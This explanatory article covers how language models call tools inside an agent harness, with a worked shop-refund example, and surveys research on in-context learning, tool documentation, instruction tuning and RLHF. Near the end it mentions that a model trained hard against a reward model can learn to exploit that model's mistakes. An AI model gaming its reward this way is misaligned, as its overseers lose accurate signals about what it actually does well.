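# The abilities that let language models use tools and act as agents

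## How a model that only writes text can operate tools

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It can explain how to cancel a flight but cannot cancel one by itself. An AI agent combines a language model with an ordinary program that reads what the model writes, carries out any action the text names in an agreed format (a web search, a database query, an edit to a file), and returns the result to the model as more text. Programmers use agents to write and test software, and companies use them for research and customer service. From 2020 on, models learned first to pick up a task from its description, then to follow instructions and write calls that a program can execute, and later to reason about the results between calls.

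Nathan Lambert's 2026 lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* gives two everyday requests that show why a model needs tools. The first is to say who is president today. A model's training text stops at some date, so its answer may be out of date, but one web search supplies the current answer. The second is to move every research paper in a downloads folder to a new directory and rename each one by date. A model without tools cannot do this, because it can only write text and the task requires changing files on a computer.

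### Prediction and training

Language models read and write tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word. From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. According to the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, an appendix to Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

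$$p_\theta(\text{text}) = p_\theta(w_1) \cdot p_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1) \cdot p_\theta(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2) \cdots p_\theta(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens of the text in order, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In each factor, the tokens to the right of the bar are the context, all the text available to the model when it produces the next token. The formula has no other input, so any information the model needs about a tool, a customer or an earlier result must be in its weights or its context. The context also has a maximum size, called the context window. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, defines the window as the number of tokens that one run of the model can use, input and output together.

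Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. The LLM literacy series, a set of explanatory pages from the University of New Mexico, compares the base and finished versions of one small model on a message from somebody who feels overwhelmed at work. The base model treats the message as a passage to continue, because its training never marked such a passage as one side of a conversation.

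All training after this stage is called post-training, and it relies mainly on two methods. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the output they want and adjust the weights so that the model is more likely to produce similar output. For tool use, the examples are records of tasks with the tool calls in the right places. Lambert writes in his textbook chapter *Tool Use and Function Calling* that these examples teach the model the format of a call and the basics of choosing a tool.

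In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can depend on whether the whole series of actions solved the problem, so this method suits tasks with many steps.

### The tool loop

The program around the model is the harness. Its central part is a loop short enough to write down in full:

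```
context = system prompt + tool declarations + user's message
repeat:
    output = model(context)
    add output to context
    if output contains no tool call:
        show output to the user and stop
    for each tool call in output:
        result = run the named tool with the given arguments
        add result to context
```

The system prompt holds the standing instructions of the operator, the business or developer who deploys the model. Each tool declaration gives the tool's name, purpose and permitted arguments, usually as a schema, a formal description that a program can check. These declarations are also text. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the company's software inserts them into the system message in a syntax the model was trained on, and they take up part of the context window.

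On each pass, the model writes either an ordinary message or a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness finds the call, runs the matching code, appends the result to the context, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call.

The model never executes anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude models receive a tool's schema and the results of their calls, but never the code behind the tool. That code usually runs on the application developer's computers. For a few common tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs both the code and the loop of calls and results on its own servers, and the application receives a finished answer.

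The model also carries nothing over from one pass to the next except what is in the text. Bolin explains that Codex resends the entire history with every request, and that the server can reuse computation it has already done because the new text begins with an exact copy of the old. An agent at its tenth step can use what it found at its first only if the harness has kept that result, or some summary of it, in the context.

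### A refund, step by step

Suppose that an online shop runs a support assistant with two tools: get_order looks up an order, and refund_order pays money back. The setting is a much smaller version of one that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built to test agents in customer service, with 500 invented customers, 1,000 orders, 15 tools and a written policy. The shop's system prompt reads:

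```
You are the support assistant of an online shop.
Today is 1 December 2026.

Refund policy
1. Look up the order before you offer a refund.
2. Refund only items delivered within the last 30 days.
3. Refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card.
4. State the item, the amount and the payment method, and wait for
   the customer's explicit yes before you issue the refund.
```

The date has to be there because a model's weights contain no clock. The tool declarations follow:

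```json
[
  {"name": "get_order",
   "description": "Returns the status, items and payment method of an order.",
   "parameters": {
     "type": "object",
     "properties": {
       "order_id": {"type": "string", "description": "Begins with #"}},
     "required": ["order_id"]}},

  {"name": "refund_order",
   "description": "Pays back the listed items. Cannot be reversed.",
   "parameters": {
     "type": "object",
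     "properties": {
       "order_id": {"type": "string"},
       "item_ids": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
       "pay_to": {"type": "string",
                  "enum": ["original_payment", "gift_card"]}},
     "required": ["order_id", "item_ids", "pay_to"]}}
]
```

A customer writes that the kettle in order #W1042 arrived broken and that she wants her money back. The harness adds her message to the context and runs the model, which writes a call:

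```json
{"id": "call_1", "name": "get_order",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "#W1042"}}
```

The harness runs the shop's lookup code and appends the result with the same identifier as the call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* also describes using an identifier to match results to calls.

```json
{"id": "call_1",
 "result": {
   "order_id": "#W1042", "status": "delivered",
   "delivered_on": "2026-11-20", "paid_with": "credit card",
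   "items": [{"item_id": "K7", "name": "Kettle", "price": 39.00},
             {"item_id": "M2", "name": "Mug", "price": 12.00}]}}
```

The context now contains everything the policy asks for. The kettle arrived 11 days ago, it cost $39, and the customer paid by credit card. Under rule 4 the refund has to wait, so the right output at this point is a question, such as "I can refund $39.00 for the kettle to your credit card. Shall I go ahead?" It contains no call, so the loop stops and the harness shows it to the customer. She agrees. The harness appends her answer and starts the loop again, and the model writes:

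```json
{"id": "call_2", "name": "refund_order",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "#W1042", "item_ids": ["K7"],
               "pay_to": "original_payment"}}
```

The shop's payment code runs and returns its result:

```json
{"id": "call_2", "result": {"status": "refunded", "amount": 39.00}}
```

On its last pass the model writes "I have refunded $39.00 to your credit card," and the loop ends.

The model ran four times, but the money moved only once, when the shop's code executed the second call. A model could write the same closing sentence to the customer without ever having written that call. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. If an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the test is whether the reservation exists in the database. Yao and colleagues likewise compare the shop's database at the end of a conversation with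 the state it should be in, and they also check that the replies contain the information the customer needed.

### The abilities that the refund requires

Four short outputs draw on several different abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others.

The model has to work out what each tool does and when to use it from a few lines of description in its context, since its training data contained nothing about this shop's refund_order. This is in-context learning, which means doing a new task from text in the context with no change to the weights. OpenAI advises developers to check whether an intern could use a function correctly with only the text that the model receives.

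A model may understand a tool perfectly and still use it when the policy forbids it. Code can enforce some of the policy's rules. The schema above allows only two values for pay_to, so a harness that checks calls against it will reject a refund to anyone else's account. But refund_order doesn't check the 30 days or the customer's consent, so a call made too early would go through. The shop that Yao and colleagues built also enforces only some rules in code. It returns an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile, but other rules appear only in the policy. The researchers point out that their scoring can also miss violations, since an agent that skips the confirmation can still leave the database in the correct state.

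The call must name an existing tool and include the required arguments with the right types, or the harness cannot run it. Developers train models to write valid calls and can also force the output to fit the schema. A valid call can still contain wrong values. For example, a call for order #W1024 fits the schema even if the correct order is #W1042. In 2024 tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 0.46 calls with nonexistent identifiers per retail task, and the older GPT-3.5 averaged 2.08.

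After each result, the model must choose the next step. If get_order had returned a delivery date in September, the model should have refused and explained why. If it had returned an error, perhaps the model should have asked the user to check the order number. The harness has no instructions for these cases and runs whatever call comes next, so the plan exists only in what the model writes.

Finally, the model has to keep doing all this over many steps. If it got each step right 99% of the time, and errors were independent, it would complete four steps without an error 96% of the time but 100 steps only 37% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and an agent can often recover after an error message. But it explains why success on a short exchange is weak evidence of success on a long one. Bolin notes that a coding agent may make hundreds of calls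 before it replies to the user.

Failures in practice divide in a similar way. Yao and colleagues read 36 failed retail conversations by GPT-4o. In 55% of them, the agent had filled in a wrong argument or given the customer wrong or missing information. In another 25%, it had made the wrong kind of call because it misunderstood the shop's rules, and in 19% it had handled only part of a longer request. The sample is small and the model dates from 2024, so these shares are weak evidence about current agents, but the different kinds of failure need different remedies.

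### Tool use, function calling and code execution

Function calling is a kind of tool use, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Lambert treats tool use as the general method, in which a model writes a structured request, a program executes it, and the model continues from the result. In function calling, the arguments must also fit a declared schema, as in both calls of the refund example. OpenAI's guide treats "function calling" and "tool calling" as two names for one feature, but it also defines a function as a specific kind of tool, one with a JSON schema.

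In code execution the tool is a programming language interpreter, and the model's request is a program. OpenAI's interface accepts such requests as free text, with no schema for the arguments. Lambert's example is the task of printing π to 50 digits. A model that recites the digits from memory may get one wrong, whereas a model that writes a short program leaves the arithmetic to the interpreter. The shop could work this way as well, and the assistant might then write:

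```python
order = get_order("#W1042")
days = (date(2026, 12, 1) - order.delivered_on).days
print(order.items, days <= 30)
```

The interpreter would count the days exactly, and one program could go through twenty orders without running the model again for each one. But the shop would give up some control. With two declared functions, it knows every action the assistant can take, while a program can do anything the interpreter has access to. Coding agents therefore usually run programs in a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files and the network. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox covers the agent's own command-line tool, but external tools that a user connects must enforce their own limits.

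### Why a score belongs to a model and its harness

A harness does more than run the loop. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) says it also controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back, how the system recovers from failures and when a run may stop. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), the purpose of all this is to give the model the context it needs at every step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. Many researchers call the harness a scaffold. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the popularity of the formula "agent = model + harness" to articles that Trivedy wrote for the software company LangChain in early 2026.

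In the shop example, the same model would get different scores on a test of refund handling under three different harnesses. One might return the whole order record, while another cuts long results short to save space and loses the delivery date, which the model needs to apply rule 2. A third might hold every refund until the customer presses a confirmation button, so that no model could break rule 4. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, measured this kind of effect on programming tasks with a small context window. Changing only the harness settings raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169.

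Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and found that no harness led consistently, and that a harness that improved one model's performance could reduce another's. One therefore can't compare the models alone by subtracting a fixed number of points for each harness, and an agent's score is hard to interpret without the names of both the model and the harness.

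## Learning a task from the prompt (from 2020)

The shop's assistant could use get_order and refund_order because the context described them. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed how much a model can learn this way. They trained GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. At the time, developers usually prepared a model for a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of examples or more. Brown and colleagues instead put the task in the context and had GPT-3 continue the text, without changing its weights.

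They compared three kinds of prompt, in which a "shot" is a solved example. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt contains as many as fit, typically 10 to 100 in GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens. One of their tasks was to remove symbols inserted between the letters of a word. A few-shot prompt for it could look like this:

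```
Remove the extra symbols from each word.

r!e.f/u!n.d = refund
k/e!t.t l!e = kettle
o.r!d/e r =
```

The examples affect the answer only by changing the probabilities of the next tokens. With $k$ examples, each an input $x_i$ and an output $y_i$, the most probable answer to a new input $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; p_\theta(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

GPT-3's scores on three tasks are now history, but the differences between the rows are still informative:

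| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Analogies from a US college entrance test | 53.7% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| Removing inserted symbols | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |

Examples added only 7 points on trivia, where the answers have to come from the model's weights anyway. On the symbol task, GPT-3 failed on almost every word without examples but got most words right with them. It almost never reversed the spelling of a word correctly, even with 100 examples.

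Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million weights. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with model size and few-shot accuracy rose faster, so larger models gained more from the same examples.

### Induction heads

Researchers have since looked inside models for the mechanism. Language models of this kind are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and every layer adds something to it. Components called attention heads carry information from one token to another. For the token at position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for each position $j$ up to that point, and outputs the weighted sum

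$$z_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed from the token at position $j$. When $a_{ij}$ is large, token $i$ is said to attend to token $j$.

An induction head completes the sequence A B … A with B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe it as the work of two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the token after it. The vector at B now records that A came before.
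2. In a later layer, when the model reaches the second A, the induction head attends to the position whose recorded predecessor is A. That position is B.
3. The induction head's output raises the probability that the next token is B.

Suppose a customer's message contains the order number #W1042, which consists of two tokens, "#W10" and "42". When the model later writes "#W10" in a tool call, an induction head can raise the probability of "42", even though the order number never appeared in the training text. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens.

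Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the circuit needs two layers because B and the second A share no information at the start. They trained a very small transformer to look up labels in a list of pairs, and it developed this circuit. For a simplified version of the model, they proved that the training time before the circuit appears grows with the square of the context length.

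Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th, since a model that uses context well should predict the later token better. Early in training, this measure improved suddenly, just as induction heads formed. When a change to the architecture changed when the heads formed, the timing of the improvement changed with it, and removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they had mainly correlations and described their case as preliminary.

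### Function vectors

Copying cannot explain every few-shot answer. For example, the answer to "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" is "slow", which does not appear in the prompt, so the model has to apply the relation that the examples share.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few attention heads carry a compact code for such a relation. To find these heads, they ran GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on many prompts for one task $t$, such as giving the opposite of a word, and recorded each head's average output $\bar{a}^t$ at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so the prompts no longer showed the relation. On these shuffled prompts, they replaced the output of one head at a time with $\bar{a}^t$ and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

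They repeated this over many tasks and kept the 10 heads, out of 448, with the largest average effect. The sum of those heads' average outputs for a task is its function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^t$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. The test adds $v_t$ to the model's internal vector about a third of the way up the layers while the model processes a prompt with no examples. Over six tasks, this raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. These figures cover only questions the model could answer when it had real examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger.

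The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When given the prompt "When I think of the word [query word], it usually means", GPT-J almost never produced the word's opposite. With the vector for opposites, it did so 68% of the time.

### Which heads matter for few-shot accuracy

Olsson and colleagues and Todd and colleagues had each found a different kind of attention head that seemed to explain in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared both kinds in the same 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

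They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they fed the model 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ followed by the same 50 again, $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$. The score adds up how strongly each repeated token attends to the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

They averaged this over 1,000 random sequences and scaled it to lie between 0 and 1. The function-vector score is Todd and colleagues' measure. For a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ with correct answer $y$, it is the rise in the probability of $y$ when the head's average output for the task replaces its actual output:

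$$S_{FV} = p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{p},\, a := \bar{a}^t) - p_\theta(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

The heads with the highest function-vector scores were mostly different from those with the highest induction scores. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads, and vice versa.

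This correlation makes it harder to learn what each kind of head does by disabling it. Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads by replacing each one's output with its average across tasks, which removed information about the particular prompt. They then tested the model on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Disabling the top induction heads lowered accuracy, and disabling the top function-vector heads lowered it more. However, some of the disabled induction heads also scored high as function-vector heads, so accuracy could have fallen because they lost that second role.

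The researchers therefore repeated the test, but when they disabled induction heads, they spared any that were also in the top 2% for function vectors, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling the remaining induction heads did about as little damage as disabling randomly chosen heads. Disabling the remaining function-vector heads still reduced accuracy sharply, and the difference grew with model size. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

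Earlier researchers had reached a different conclusion mainly because they measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens instead of few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt computed this difference too. In models with more than 345 million weights, disabling induction heads affected it more than disabling function-vector heads did, the opposite of the result for few-shot accuracy. A plausible reason is that names and phrases recur in long texts, so copying helps a model predict later tokens, while few-shot tasks require it to apply a relation to a new word. Earlier experiments also hadn't separated heads that play both roles, and some used only very small models.

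The two mechanisms may still be related. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up as strong function-vector heads had first scored high on induction, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more complex one, but they didn't test this by blocking induction heads during training. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads appeared.

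Induction heads also remain important for tasks that consist of continuing a pattern. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences in which the wider pattern determined which token followed a given token. Some induction heads learned from the context which earlier occurrence of the token to follow. When the researchers disabled all induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, accuracy fell to chance.

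These experiments all used models much smaller than current ones, and most of the few-shot tasks needed only a short answer. The results are good evidence that a model can build an internal representation of a task from examples in its context, but weaker evidence about how a current model handles two pages of tool descriptions.

### Do examples teach a task or only identify it?

GPT-3 can translate a word after seeing ten French translations, but it didn't learn French from those examples. They may only have indicated which of its existing abilities to use. Brown and colleagues raised this problem and thought that GPT-3 probably learned tasks like unscrambling words from the prompt, that it must have learned translation in training, and that other tasks lay somewhere in between.

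Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether models learn a task from the pairs of inputs and labels in a prompt. They used 26 datasets in which the model chooses among fixed answers, such as whether a review is positive or negative, and put 16 examples in each prompt. Then they replaced the correct labels with labels drawn at random. Accuracy usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points and stayed much higher than with no examples, which suggests that the models had not learned the task from the pairs.

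Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups Min and colleagues tried. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. When the examples didn't pair inputs with labels, the model did about as well as with no examples, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and what format to use. They wrote that their results suggest models do not learn new tasks from a prompt, if learning strictly means picking up the relation between inputs and labels from the examples.

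Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, reanalysed these experiments and found that correct labels did affect performance in some settings. The averages obscured some large effects, such as the drop of nearly 14 points that Min and colleagues themselves report for GPT-J on one dataset of financial phrases.

Random labels are also a weak test, because a model can ignore them and rely on what it learned in training. A stricter test is to flip the labels, so that every positive review in the prompt is labeled "negative" and every negative one "positive". The examples then contradict the usual meaning of the words, and a model can't follow both. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that small models ignored the flipped labels, whereas large models could follow them. Large models could also learn to sort texts under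 meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", when only the examples showed what each label meant.

Even so, prior associations persist. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models from the LLaMA and Falcon families usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with ordinary ones.

Todd and colleagues' experiments bear on this dispute, though they were not designed to settle it. On questions that GPT-J could answer with correct examples, it got 5.5% right with no examples and 39.1% with examples whose answers had been shuffled. The tasks included giving opposites and naming capital cities, where the model has to produce a word of its own. Examples with wrong answers thus gave a bit more than a third of the benefit of correct ones. Presumably they still showed that the answer should be, say, a city, but not which relation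 to apply.

These results support Brown and colleagues' view that the answer depends on the task. For familiar tasks, examples mostly indicate which known task to do. Large models can also learn a new relation from the context, but less reliably when that relation conflicts with their training. The refund assistant needs both abilities. It learned what a refund is in training, but it has to learn from the context that this shop allows 30 days, even if most shops in its training data allowed 14.

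### Documentation and trial and error

A developer can teach a model to use a tool with demonstrations, which are sample requests with the correct calls, or with documentation, which describes the tool in words. Demonstrations get unwieldy as the number of tools grows, and each covers only one case. An example of a refund to a credit card doesn't show that gift cards are also allowed, but the schema for refund_order lists both. In 2023, Hsieh and colleagues argued in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models* that documentation can replace demonstrations altogether. The tool declarations in the refund example take this approach and contain no sample calls.

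This makes the model dependent on the quality of the documentation, and real documentation is often incomplete or wrong. Some tools are also hard to document at all. Even the makers of a search engine can't say exactly which queries will work best. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, tested whether models can learn such tools by using them. Their benchmark has three parts:

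- Simple functions, such as one that computes the area of a polygon, with meaningless names and most or all of their documentation removed.
- Chess, where the model never chooses a move itself. On each turn it picks one of several undocumented chess programs, which differ in strength or in the phase of the game they play well.
- Hard research questions, with several unlabelled search tools that each cover a different kind of document.

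The researchers also built a method called ToolObserver. An agent attempts the task with the tool descriptions it has. A second model, the editor, reads the full record of the attempt, including error messages, and rewrites the descriptions before the agent tries again. For the simple functions, the editor never sees the correct answer, and the process stops when it has no more changes to make, after three or four rounds on average in the hardest setting. For chess and search, the editor works from a set of practice tasks and also sees how well each attempt went. In both cases, the editor puts the lessons from the attempts into the tool descriptions, which the agent reads in its context, and no weights change.

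When the functions had meaningless names and no documentation, GPT-5 completed 80% of the function tasks after this process. With Play2Prompt, an earlier method that tries out each tool separately before the task begins, it completed 44% and used 7.5 times as many tokens on exploration. When the functions had descriptions but no list of arguments, GPT-5 at first scored zero because it kept calling them without arguments. ToolObserver raised its score to 86%, compared with the 95% it scored with the original documentation.

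The gains were smaller where a single call reveals little about a tool. An agent can learn immediately from an error message that an argument is missing, but it has to compare the results of many games to find out which of three chess programs is strongest. With chess programs that specialised in different phases of the game, GPT-5 picked the best one 24% of the time with no documentation, 40% after ToolObserver and 64% with accurate descriptions. When the programs differed in overall strength, ToolObserver raised this rate only from 25% to 29%, while accurate descriptions raised it to 100%. In the search task with an additional general search tool, accuracy rose only from 21.8% to 22.1%, compared with 27.8% with accurate descriptions.

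GPT-5's choices also depended heavily on how complete the descriptions were. With Play2Prompt's descriptions, it kept choosing the second-strongest chess program because the description of the strongest was too vague.

Some benchmarks now directly test whether agents improve with practice. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has agents play the card game Earthborne Rangers ten times and scores only the last two games, leaving the first eight for exploring and taking notes. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* runs agents through sequences of related tasks. Two systems that use plain in-context learning, one with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one with GPT-5.4, lead its leaderboard. They rank slightly ahead of the coding agent Claude Code running the same Sonnet model, so a more elaborate harness did not help there.

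### Learning new material from long contexts

The refund policy has four rules, and most of the demonstrations in the experiments above were a line or two long, but a real company's manual may run to hundreds of pages. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn substantial new material from their context and use it. Experts wrote 500 contexts, averaging about 10,000 tokens, with 1,899 tasks based on them. The experts invented much of the content, including the legal system of a fictional country and new programming languages, and altered or chose the rest so that models would be unlikely to know it from training. To check this, the researchers gave a model the tasks without the contexts, and it solved fewer than 1% of them.

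With the contexts, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. All ten date from 2025, so newer models may well do better. The scoring is also very strict, because a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion, and tasks have about 17 criteria on average. Small error rates add up here as they do over many steps. If errors were independent, a model that met each criterion 92% of the time would pass only 24% of the tasks. Models could therefore get these scores even if their answers were mostly right. But an agent that gets most of a procedure right can still cause damage by missing a step.

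One of the tasks resembles the refund example. The context documents an invented system for controlling delivery drones. The user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks by calling a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to call it, but the alternative plan it offered was incomplete. The plan left out the request for airspace clearance, which is documented and mandatory, and didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination.

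GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55% of its failures and used the context incorrectly in 62%; in many cases it did both. Models with higher scores tended to ignore less, but all ten misused the context at similar rates. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%, and all the models compared by input length did worse on longer inputs.

Models were also better at applying stated rules than at working out rules from data. They solved an average of about 12% of the tasks that required discovering a law from experimental records or understanding a simulated environment, roughly 6 points less than on the other tasks. The same distinction applies to an agent, which may read a tool's documentation or have to infer the tool's behaviour from a log of past calls.

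Company manuals can be much longer than these contexts. In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark at the insurer Manulife whose tasks require a model to follow a manual with tens of thousands of rules. Each task has one exact answer, which the model must reach through a series of interdependent steps that draw on different sections of the manual. The researchers concluded that benchmarks with only a few steps may overestimate how well models can follow such procedures.

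## Training models to do what they are told (from 2021)

GPT-3 could do useful tasks when given few-shot prompts, but people usually just ask for what they want. A base model may continue such a request instead of fulfilling it. Given the prompt "Write a polite reply to a customer whose kettle arrived broken," the model might write the reply, but it might also write "Write a second reply to a customer who received the wrong mug," because such sentences also appear in lists of exercises. Next-token training does not make the reply more likely just because it is useful.

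### Instruction tuning

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, fine-tuned a base model with 137 billion weights on many tasks phrased as instructions, a method they called instruction tuning. They took 62 existing datasets, for tasks such as translation and question answering, and wrote ten templates for each that turn an entry into a request. Up to three of the ten reversed the task. For a dataset of film reviews, the results might look like this:

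```
Is this review positive or negative? "The plot drags."  ->  negative
Did the reviewer like the film? "The plot drags."       ->  no
Write a negative film review.                           ->  "The plot drags."
```

A model trained on one set of film reviews will probably do well on another, but that is weak evidence that it can follow a new instruction. Wei and colleagues therefore grouped the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and tested each model only on types missing from its training. For example, before testing whether a model could judge if one sentence follows from another, they removed every dataset of that kind from its training, along with the paraphrasing datasets, because the tasks are similar.

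The tuned model, FLAN, outscored GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given examples. For each dataset, FLAN used the prompt template that had worked best on separate development data. On 10 datasets, it outscored GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given a few examples. The method helped little on tasks that already resemble next-token prediction, such as choosing the right ending for a sentence. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven such tasks.

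Wei and colleagues also found that adding more clusters to the training data kept improving scores on new types of task, with no sign of levelling off at seven clusters. Models trained on the same inputs and outputs without the instructions did much worse, so practice on many tasks was not enough by itself. Instruction tuning helped models with 68 billion weights or more on new types of task, but it made models with 8 billion or fewer worse, perhaps because learning the training tasks used up their capacity.

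### Learning from human preferences

Research datasets favour tasks with one right answer, since those are easy to score. OpenAI's customers mostly wanted something else. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of their requests, and classification and question answering only about 18%. To train on such requests, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, relied on the judgment of about 40 contractors, whom they called labellers. They turned GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT in three stages:

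1. Labellers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts. They had written most of these prompts themselves, and the rest came from customers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked several responses from best to worst. A separate model with 6 billion weights, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the responses they preferred.
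3. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 further prompts, all from customers, and the reward model's scores served as the reward for reinforcement learning. This stage needed no new human labels.

In the second stage, a labeller ranked between 4 and 9 responses at once. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs, so nine responses give 36 comparisons. For one prompt $x$, the loss that training minimises is

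$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response in a pair, $y_l$ is the other one, and $r$ is the reward model's score. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability that the labeller prefers $y_w$. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, that probability is 88% and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 12% and the pair adds 2.13.

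The reward model only approximates human judgment. It predicted the preferences of labellers outside its training data 69.6% of the time, and the labellers themselves agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. A model trained hard against such a score can learn to write answers that exploit its mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first stage. The third stage maximises

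$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\phi(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\phi(z)\right]$$

where $p_\phi$ is the model in training and $p_{\text{SFT}}$ is the first-stage model. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was, the penalty is $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, so the answer has to earn at least that much extra reward. The last term rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text $z$ from the original training data. Without it, scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, fell.

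The evaluation used prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Labellers compared each model's responses with those of the same baseline, the 175-billion-weight model after only the first stage. InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights did better than the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. When labellers directly compared InstructGPT and GPT-3 at 175 billion weights, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (± 3 points), and 71% (± 4) when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt.

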